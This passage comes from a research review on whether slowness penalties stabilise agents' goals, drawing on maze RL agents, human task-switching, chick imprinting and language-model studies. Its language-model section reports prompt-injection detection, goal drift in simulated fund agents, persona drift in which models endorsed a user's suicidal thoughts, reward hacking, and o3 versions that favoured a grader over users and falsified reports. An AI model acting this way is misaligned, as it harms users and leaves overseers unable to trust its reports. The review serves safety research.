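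Brown and Young's mazes would suit a direct test because results without a penalty already exist for 108 agents. One could repeat the two-stage training with a slowness penalty on the latents, with an anchor on the weights, and with neither, using several random seeds for each. Testing the agents after the second stage in mazes that contain both the old and the new goal would show which goal each agent prefers. Training them further in those mazes, with reward only for the new goal, would show how long the old preference takes to disappear.

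These agents had no memory, so such an experiment would test slow features and slow weights but not a slow goal variable. Testing a slow goal variable would require an agent with a recurrent network and a cue at the start of each episode that indicates which object to find. Changing the cue partway through some test episodes would show whether the penalty helps the agent remember its goal, delays its response to a new one, or both.

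## Evidence from people and animals

Psychologists have studied the two halves of this question separately. They have measured whether people learn rewards more easily from slowly changing features, and how hard people find it to abandon a task they are holding in mind. Experiments on newborn chicks provide evidence about how an expectation of smooth change develops and how firmly it persists.

### Learning which feature pays

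Hedrich, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *An inductive bias for slowly changing features in human reinforcement learning*, had 295 people play an online game in which they collected gems that varied in colour and shape. Players could reject a gem for a guaranteed 50 coins or accept it for between 0 and 100 coins. In each block of trials, only one of the two features determined the amount. One colour (or shape) was worth the most, and the amount fell steadily with distance from it. Players had to learn by trial and error which feature mattered and which colours or shapes were worth accepting.

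One feature changed gradually from gem to gem while the other jumped around. The reward depended on the slow feature in four of the eight blocks and on the fast feature in the other four. In the first experiment, people started earning coins straight away. In the second, they first watched 30 gems go by, so they could see which feature was slow. The researchers then repeated the second experiment with a larger sample and preregistered their main analyses. They excluded 57 of these 195 people because their choices late in each block were close to random.

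The table gives average earnings per block above the 50 coins per trial expected by chance. The effect size is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people.

| Sample | People analysed | Slow feature relevant | Fast feature relevant | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 50 | 128 | 109 | 0.22 |
| Experiment 2 | 50 | 249 | 218 | 0.31 |
| Replication | 138 | 270 | 243 | 0.23 |

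The difference was not significant in the first experiment (one-sided p = 0.061), but it was in the second (0.017) and in the replication (0.004). Combining all three gave an effect size of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.39). The effect is small but fairly consistent. In the replication, 86 of the 138 people earned more when the slow feature was relevant.

When the relevant feature changes slowly, the reward does too, so repeating the last successful choice works quite well. Hedrich and colleagues fitted a model that did this, and it predicted people's choices poorly. But they couldn't rule out that people benefited from seeing similar gems in a more orderly sequence.

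### A higher learning rate for slow features

To find out how speed affected learning, Hedrich and colleagues fitted models based on a *Kalman filter*, which updates an estimate by a larger fraction when it is more uncertain. Each model represents a gem as a list of numbers x and predicts its value as V = x·w, where w holds what the player has learned about each colour and shape. After an accepted gem pays R coins, the weights change by

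αx(R − V)

The learning rate is α = U/(U + M), where U is the player's uncertainty and M is a constant for noise. As evidence accumulates, U shrinks, so later gems change the weights less.

The simplest model had one learning rate for everything, and the most flexible had separate rates for slow and fast features, and for relevant and irrelevant ones. The most flexible model fitted best, and was the best model for 67 of the 138 people in the replication. Its average learning rate for a relevant feature was 0.76 if the feature was slow and 0.68 if it was fast (p = 0.035). One weakness of this model is that it applies the "relevant" rate from the first trial, before a player could know which feature was relevant.

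So people's bias towards slow features made their estimates of value change *faster*. This is evidence that people prefer to learn from slow features, but it isn't evidence for slow weights.

Learning faster didn't clearly help people generalise. After each block, they chose between pairs of gems with new colours and shapes, without feedback. In the replication, they were right 74.9% of the time when the relevant feature had changed slowly and 74.2% when it had changed quickly. The combined effect size was 0.08, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.26, so a small benefit remains possible. An earlier conference abstract with the same title had reported better generalisation for slow features, but the final paper did not find it consistently. The test also required little generalisation, because each new colour or shape lay halfway between two familiar ones and the same feature still determined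 the value.

### When the slow feature is the wrong one

A bias towards slow features helps overall only if slow features are usually the relevant ones. When the slow feature is irrelevant, the bias directs learning to the wrong feature. The lower earnings in blocks where the fast feature was relevant are consistent with this. However, the experiment had no blocks in which both features changed at the same speed, so it can't separate the bias's benefit in one kind of block from its harm in the other.

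Hedrich and colleagues expected people to base their choices on the slow feature even when it was irrelevant, but they tested this directly and found no significant effect in any of the three samples. The learning rate for irrelevant features was also not significantly higher for slow features than for fast ones (0.34 compared with 0.29). The clearest sign of a drawback was that people with the largest advantage for slow features tended to learn less from fast features that *were* relevant. The bias seems to have made those relevant features harder to learn.

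The game made such an attachment unlikely, because the irrelevant feature varied independently of the reward and players could learn that it was irrelevant from any gem they accepted. A version with a proxy could keep the shape nearly constant for long stretches while the colour switched among several that all meant the same reward. A higher learning rate for the slow feature should lead people to attribute more of the reward to shape, and they might then follow shape when the two cues disagreed. This prediction comes from the fitted models, and the experiment didn't test it.

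People could also always see both features, whereas a slow encoder with few outputs may discard the fast one. The human results make it plausible that a learner can usefully start by assuming that rewards depend on slow features. If that assumption is wrong, a person can still learn from the fast feature, but a policy on top of an encoder that has discarded it can't.

### Why a firmly held task is hard to leave

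The closest human counterpart to a slow goal variable is the task a person is currently performing. *Stability and flexibility in cognitive control* describes the usual view that shielding a goal more strongly from distraction helps people persist but makes them slower to adapt when requirements change.

Many researchers explain this with *attractors*, states that a system settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. A ball at the bottom of a valley behaves this way, and a deeper valley takes a harder push to leave. Musslick, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints associated with cognitive control and the stability-flexibility dilemma*, built a small network with one unit for each of two tasks. Each unit excites itself and inhibits the other, so the network can hold one task or the other but not both. In the continuous version that Musslick and Bizyaeva (2019) analysed in *Stability-Flexibility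 Dilemma in Cognitive Control*, the activity a₁ of the first unit changes at the rate

−a₁ + 1 / (1 + e^(−g(a₁ − a₂ + I₁)))

where I₁ is an instruction to do the first task. The second unit follows the same equation with the labels swapped. The *gain*, g, determines how sharply each unit responds to its input. If neither unit receives an instruction and g is 2 or less, both activities settle at 0.5 and the network forgets which task it was doing. Above 2, it keeps holding the last one.

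Suppose the network is still holding the first task after its instruction has ended, and the second unit then receives a steady input. Solving the equations gives the weakest input that makes the network switch.

| Gain | Activity of the current task | Activity of the other task | Weakest input that causes a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

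An input of 0.2 would dislodge the task at a gain of 2.5 but have no lasting effect at a gain of 3. The resistance at the higher gain is good if the input is a distraction and bad if it is a valid instruction, and the equation does not distinguish the two. Unlike the Bayesian filter discussed earlier, where weak evidence eventually adds up, this network can receive a weak input forever without switching.

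Higher gain also improves performance on the current task. Suppose the task is to report the colour of some dots while ignoring their motion, and colour and motion call for opposite buttons. In the model, the net evidence for the correct button is proportional to the difference between the two activities. This difference is 0.71 at a gain of 2.5 and 0.96 at a gain of 4.

In simulations, Musslick and colleagues found that raising the gain reduced interference from the irrelevant feature but made performance drop more after a switch. The gain that gave the highest accuracy was lower when switches were more frequent, much as a Bayesian agent should hold its goal less firmly when it expects more changes.

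### What people do when switches are common

Musslick and Bizyaeva tested this prediction with dots that were mostly red or blue and tended to move up or down. A cue before each short run of trials indicated whether to report colour or motion. The task changed from one run to the next 25% of the time for one group of 31 people, and 75% of the time for another group of 27.

The slowdown on the first trial after a switch, relative to a repeated task, was larger in the people who rarely switched (p < 0.05), as expected if they held each task more firmly. But the irrelevant feature should then also have distracted them less, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how much it slowed them or how many errors it caused.

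The fitted gains were higher in the group that rarely switched, as the theory predicts. But the model assumes that gain controls both stability and flexibility, so this fit is weaker evidence for a trade-off than a difference in distraction would have been. Both groups' gains were lower than the model's optimum, which suggests that something else limits how firmly people hold a task.

Mayr and Grätz (2024), in *Does cognitive control have a general stability/flexibility tradeoff problem?*, review evidence that the trade-off is less general than the model implies. In one eye-tracking study, people switched tasks more easily on trials where they avoided looking at stimuli from the other task, so stability and flexibility rose together. The same study did find a trade-off when switches became more frequent: people switched more easily, but the tasks interfered with each other more. Studies comparing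 individuals have mostly found that the two abilities are unrelated or positively correlated.

Newer studies still disagree about whether stability and flexibility trade off. *Control dilemma* found that people became more stable and less flexible as distractors became more common, and that a model with a single shared control fitted best. *Behavioral and Computational Mechanisms of Independent Cognitive Stability and Flexibility Adaptation*, a dissertation, found that people adjusted the two independently in three experiments, and that only a model with two separate controls reproduced the data. It attributes trade-offs to people saving effort when they have no incentive to be both stable and flexible. *Contextual control demands determine whether stability and flexibility trade off* (Geddert and Egner, 2024) also treats the trade-off as dependent on context.

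*A normative account of the trade-off between cognitive stability and flexibility* defends the attractor model. In two experiments, when people switched tasks often, their behaviour broadly fitted shallower attractors. The paper argues that the usual measures, such as switch costs, don't always reveal this change, which could make stability and flexibility look independent when they aren't. This might explain why the dots experiment found no difference in distraction, but it also makes the theory harder to test without first assuming a particular model.

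Mayr and Grätz propose that people store tasks as locations on something like a map. A more precise location is harder to confuse with its neighbours and easier to find again. If they are right, a clearly represented goal could resist distraction and still be easy to replace. GateL0RD's memory combined similar properties, since its gates mostly stayed shut but opened when something relevant changed.

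Mayr and Grätz also describe a form of persistence that doesn't depend on the current goal. People alternated between blocks of an easy, dominant task and a harder one, with occasional interruptions for arithmetic. Interruptions especially hurt performance when people returned to the easy task, even though they had not just been doing the harder one. This pattern did not appear in people who had never done the harder task, so Mayr and Grätz attribute it to long-term memories of that task. An artificial agent could have the same problem. Making its goal variable quicker to update would not remove an old preference stored in its weights, like those Brown and Young found in their maze agents.

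In all these experiments, the researchers told people which task to do, and both tasks were legitimate. The results are therefore only weak evidence about whether someone would give up a wrong goal they had inferred from rewards. Gain is also different from a slowness penalty. A recurrent network trained with such a penalty might learn deep attractors, or it might learn to average its inputs, and we can't determine which from human reaction times.

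### Chicks reared in smooth and broken worlds

Researchers can control everything a newborn chick sees. Chicks can walk soon after hatching, and they *imprint* on an object they see early in life, becoming attached to it and trying to stay near it. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* explains that researchers can raise each chick in a chamber without real objects, where computers display virtual ones and record the chick's behaviour continuously for up to two weeks.

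*The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience* used this method to test whether chicks need smooth visual change. Some chicks grew up with a virtual object that moved smoothly, and others with one whose appearance did not change smoothly. The first group learned to recognise their object from new viewpoints and tell it apart from others. The second group was worse at both. *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition* also found impaired recognition in chicks raised without smooth motion.

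This supports the temporal coherence prior in a living brain, but the researchers changed what the chicks saw, not how their brains learned. The equivalent experiment on a network is to shuffle its training data, as Wiest did with the digits, rather than add a slowness penalty.

The evidence that chicks also prefer slow objects is weaker. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, tried to replicate a reported preference for slowly rotating objects. Chicks instead spent 58% of their time near the faster of two complex shapes, and changing the video's frame rate didn't reverse the result. This doesn't contradict the recognition experiments, because chicks could prefer fast objects and still learn better from smoothly moving ones.

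An expectation of continuity can also be very hard to change. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind the other. Four more chicks saw the object reappear from behind the screen it had gone behind. After four days and thousands of these events, the researchers hid the object and measured where each chick waited.

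All eight chicks spent more of the first minute by the screen the object had gone behind, including the four raised in the unnatural world, where that had always been the wrong screen. Chicks that simply went to where they last saw the object would make the same choices, although most chicks in a companion experiment could follow an object that a moving screen had carried out of sight. Wood and colleagues speculate that the expectation forms before hatching and is then protected by a critical period, after which some brain structures stop changing. Experience can still affect it, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump develop impaired object permanence.

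This resembles entrenchment of a belief rather than a goal. Both groups of chicks were trying to rejoin the object they had imprinted on, but those from the unnatural world looked in the wrong place because their expectation about how objects move had not adapted. An artificial agent with the right goal could fail in the same way if training fixed its representation of the world too early.

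## Evidence from language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The wording changes with every token, but the topic, the task and the character the model is playing can stay the same for thousands of tokens. If a language model has a slow goal variable, it is probably one of these.

Most current language models are transformers, which have no single memory that they update at each step. For each new token, a transformer computes new latents using stored results from earlier tokens, including those in the instruction that assigned its goal, so the difference between a slow encoder and a slow memory is less sharp than in a recurrent agent. A transformer can recover its goal from the instruction, but all the other text can weaken the instruction's influence.

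### Slowness penalties in older language models

Krueger and Memisevic (2015), in *Regularizing RNNs by Stabilizing Activations*, trained recurrent language models with a penalty on changes in the overall size of the hidden state, which left the state free to change direction. In one simple network, the penalty stopped activations from growing exponentially past the training sequence length, so the network could handle much longer sequences.

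*Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs* (Merity, McCann and Socher, 2017) used a true slowness penalty, proportional to the distance between successive hidden states. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, fell from 78.4 to 74.1 with the best penalty and to 74.7 with a stronger one. However, the penalty applied only to the LSTM's output and not to its long-term memory, where a goal would be more likely to persist. Neither study measured goals, since the models only had to predict text or recognise speech.

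### Slow features inside a trained model

Recent work on slowness in transformers mostly concerns tools for interpreting them. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a model's latents for each token as a combination of features from a large dictionary. Only a few features are active at once, which makes them easier to interpret. Standard versions treat each token separately and often find very local features, such as one for the word "The" at the start of a sentence.

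In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserved 20% of about 16,000 features for information that persists through a text. An extra training term made these slow features similar for neighbouring tokens and different for tokens from other texts. Probes trained on exam questions identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better with these autoencoders than with standard ones. The slow features carried most of this information, while the remaining features captured grammar.

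When the researchers joined unrelated passages, the most active features usually changed at the boundaries. Some stayed active in the next passage, which may mean that the model still held information about the previous one.

When Bhalla and colleagues used a plain penalty on squared change instead of the contrast with other texts, probe accuracy fell by 0.07 for the subject and 0.10 for the question. Comparing each token with a random earlier one, instead of its immediate neighbour, raised accuracy for the question by 0.11 and lowered it for grammar by 0.10. The features the tool finds therefore depend on the timescale its designers choose.

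The consistency term shaped the tool and left the language model itself unchanged, so the experiment can't show what a slowness penalty would do to a model's behaviour. A topic is also different from a goal. Two agents managing the same fund, one for profit and one for low emissions, would write about much the same topic. Bhalla and colleagues list a speaker's intent among the things that should change slowly, but their probes tested for topic.

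*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that some of the persistence is in the language model itself. Even with a standard sparse autoencoder, the model's latents stayed aligned with a feature's direction after the feature had been active. The alignment lasted longer in continuous documents than in sequences of unrelated sentences. *Priors in Time* (2025) separates latents into a part predictable from earlier context and a new part, and finds that the predictable part matches the slow components.

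In Luo and colleagues' own tool, each feature has an exponential smoother like the one described earlier, and training sets how much of its previous value the feature keeps. At the maximum of 0.999 per token, half of a feature's value remains after about 693 tokens. After training, most features decayed quickly. The slowest ones predicted the current subject nearly as well as features the researchers had selected using the subject labels.

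Luo and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent reads, such as an email. A small language model read records of another agent's work, and the researchers used a probe to detect whether that agent had encountered an injection. Fast features worked best at the end of the suspicious text, but slow features kept a clearer signal up to 350 tokens later. Strengthening or weakening the slow features also changed the small model's answer when asked whether an injection had occurred.

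The slow features retained information about an instruction the agent should ignore. This could be useful for monitoring, but it also means that persistence alone doesn't distinguish an attacker's instruction from a user's. The experiment included only failed attacks and didn't alter the agent performing the task, so it doesn't show whether such features ever represent the goal an agent is pursuing.

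### Drifting from a goal and failing to switch

Studies of goal drift measure agents' behavior but not their internal representations. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in the simulated fund. They scored drift by comparing each agent's behavior under pressure with its behavior in a baseline run without pressure. An agent that put 80% of its available money into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. A separate score measured the agent's failure to sell unsuitable stocks it already held.

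When the agent was simply told to maximise profit and was pressured to cut emissions, its final scores were between 0.51 and 0.93. With the goals reversed, they were between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated this drift.

In another test, the agent was told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Even with the emphatic instruction, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted little after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

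Arike and colleagues call both results goal drift, but they are opposite failures. The agents gave up their original goal under pressure, and they kept pursuing a temporary goal after its phase had ended. A goal variable that changes more slowly might help agents resist pressure, but it would probably also make it harder for them to switch goals, unless it represented the whole plan, including when to return to the original goal.

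| Test | How an agent fails | Likely effect of a slower goal variable |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and news favour another goal | It gives up the assigned goal | Helps |
| A temporary goal ends | It keeps pursuing the temporary goal | Harms |
| The standing instruction changes | It keeps pursuing the old goal | Harms |
| The agent takes over from one that has drifted | It copies the other agent's behaviour | Depends on whether the instruction or past behaviour sets the variable |

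These effects are predictions, because none of the studies changed how slowly a goal variable updates.

Arike and colleagues tested why agents failed to switch by replacing the temporary phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly all cases, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

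Menon and colleagues found that under ordinary pressure, only GPT-4o mini drifted more than slightly over 30 steps. But when newer models took over the fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered better in a second environment, where they set the order of patients in an emergency room queue.

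Qwen3-235B also kept its old goal when the standing instruction changed. Both failures would make sense if the model inferred its goal largely from what had happened so far, because it would then rely too heavily on the record of past actions, whether another agent's or its own. Giving more weight to the current instruction should help with both, whereas averaging over more of the past could make both worse. This doesn't explain every model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash inherited drift but switched goals reliably. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering also switched well, unlike the standard one.

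The scores can also overstate how long a goal lasts. Menon and colleagues measure roughly the share of money in the wrong stocks, and those stocks stay in a portfolio until someone sells them. In one test, models put new money into the right stocks but kept their old ones. This was a failure, because the instructions required them to use their whole budget, but their new purchases followed the right goal.

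A model can also drift towards preferences it acquired in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents instructions that set one value against another, such as efficiency against security. The agents were more likely to break an instruction that opposed a strongly held value, such as security or privacy, than one that supported it. Pressure and a growing context also contributed. Making the variable that holds the current instruction change more slowly might protect the instruction for longer, but the preference would remain in the weights. Whether that protection is good depends on the instruction, since drift towards security is sometimes what the agent's designers would want.

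### Keeping a model in character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, came closest to intervening on something like a slow goal variable. They asked three open-weight models to play 275 roles, such as reviewer and ghost, and recorded the average latents for each. The *assistant axis* is the direction from the average of these roles' latents to those of the model's default character, a helpful AI assistant.

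The researchers then tracked the models' positions on this axis over conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Models further from the default were more likely to answer a harmful question, though the role also mattered. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

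To limit this movement, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*. When the latents' position p along the axis v is below a threshold τ, the method adds (τ − p)v to the latents, which raises their position to τ. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged. Lu and colleagues set τ near the average position for ordinary assistant replies and applied the method to several neighbouring layers of the network at every token.

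Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a role to elicit harmful answers. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If such prompts worked 80% of the time without capping, they would still work about 32% of the time with it.

Capping also helped in individual conversations. Without it, Qwen 3 32B encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, and Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Given the same user messages with capping, Qwen responded more cautiously, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

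Capping limits where a model can be on the axis, while a slowness penalty discourages it from moving quickly along the axis. Suppose the threshold is 2 and an ordinary position is 5.

| Movement along the axis | Total squared change | Effect of capping |
|---|---|---|
| Drops from 5 to 3 and returns, in one step each way | 8 | None |
| Falls from 5 to −5 in 100 equal steps | 1 | Stops the fall at 2 |
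| Stays at −5 | 0 | Raises the position to 2 |

A quadratic slowness penalty is largest for the harmless dip and zero while the variable stays in the wrong place. It is also small for gradual drift, which is often what people want to prevent. The success of capping is therefore evidence for keeping a variable within a region that people already know to be good, but only weak evidence for slowness, which neither requires that knowledge nor can use it.

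The model's position on the axis may not change very slowly. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in the position of the next reply. They conclude that the position depends more on this message than on where the model was before. In one conversation, a harmful role moved Qwen away from the default, and a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back.

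A small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) capped Qwen only while it was writing. This barely changed its position while it read the user's messages, which suggests that the model doesn't hold its character continuously. It may instead recover its character from the stored results of its earlier replies.

Longer sessions can produce drift that did not appear in Lu and colleagues' short coding conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that some changed substantially in character. Some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compacting the earlier context did not reliably restore the default character.

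An agent's goals also involve more than its character. An agent managing a fund could sound exactly like a helpful assistant while buying the wrong stocks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies the method to something closer to goals. It uses both upper and lower limits against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. These limits still depend on finding the right direction and threshold. Lu and colleagues tested capping on two open-weight models without reasoning enabled, so it may work differently in the strongest current models.

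### Goals that move during training

Capping leaves the weights unchanged, but a model's goals can also shift when training changes the weights. In the o3 training run described earlier, Højmark and colleagues found that the model's beliefs about the grader affected promise-breaking much more in a late version than in an early one. They found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

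They also used choices with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They trained copies of four versions of o3 to believe that the grader preferred one style while users, OpenAI's leadership or European law preferred the other. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions chose the grader's supposed preference more often. The change was much smaller in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later versions weren't just responding more strongly to any new belief. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, and all the evidence about change during training comes from a single run.

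If the early version had better goals, slower weights might have preserved them. But it already sided with the grader to some extent, and holding its weights in place could also have prevented it from learning the skills the training was meant to teach. In Brown and Young's maze agents, by contrast, an early goal lasted too long. Neither result supports slowing all the weights without first checking which goals they encode.

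The late version of o3 also illustrates how a stable goal can produce unstable behaviour. Whether it usually kept its promise depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, but it may have been trying to satisfy the grader either way. If a slowly changing variable represented that goal, the goal would remain stable, but the model's honesty could still vary with what the grader rewards.

### The missing experiment

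None of these studies trained a language model with a slowness penalty and then measured its goals. A direct test could start with an open-weight model and the simulated fund. Researchers would first look for latents that distinguish an instruction to maximise profit from one to minimise emissions, and check that changing them changes the agent's purchases. They could then train one copy of the model with a slowness penalty on those latents, one with the same penalty on unrelated latents, and one with no penalty. Penalising changes between whole turns, as well as between neighbouring tokens, would help to catch gradual drift.

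Some training episodes should include legitimate changes of goal, so that the agent has a chance to learn to tell them from pressure. After training, every copy would face emails favouring the other goal, a record of another agent's drift, and a legitimate change of instruction. If the penalty only made the goal harder to change, the agent should resist the emails better but respond more slowly to the new instruction. Better results on both would suggest that it had learned the distinction. Højmark and colleagues' method could then test whether the penalty had also changed how readily the model sides with a grader over its users.
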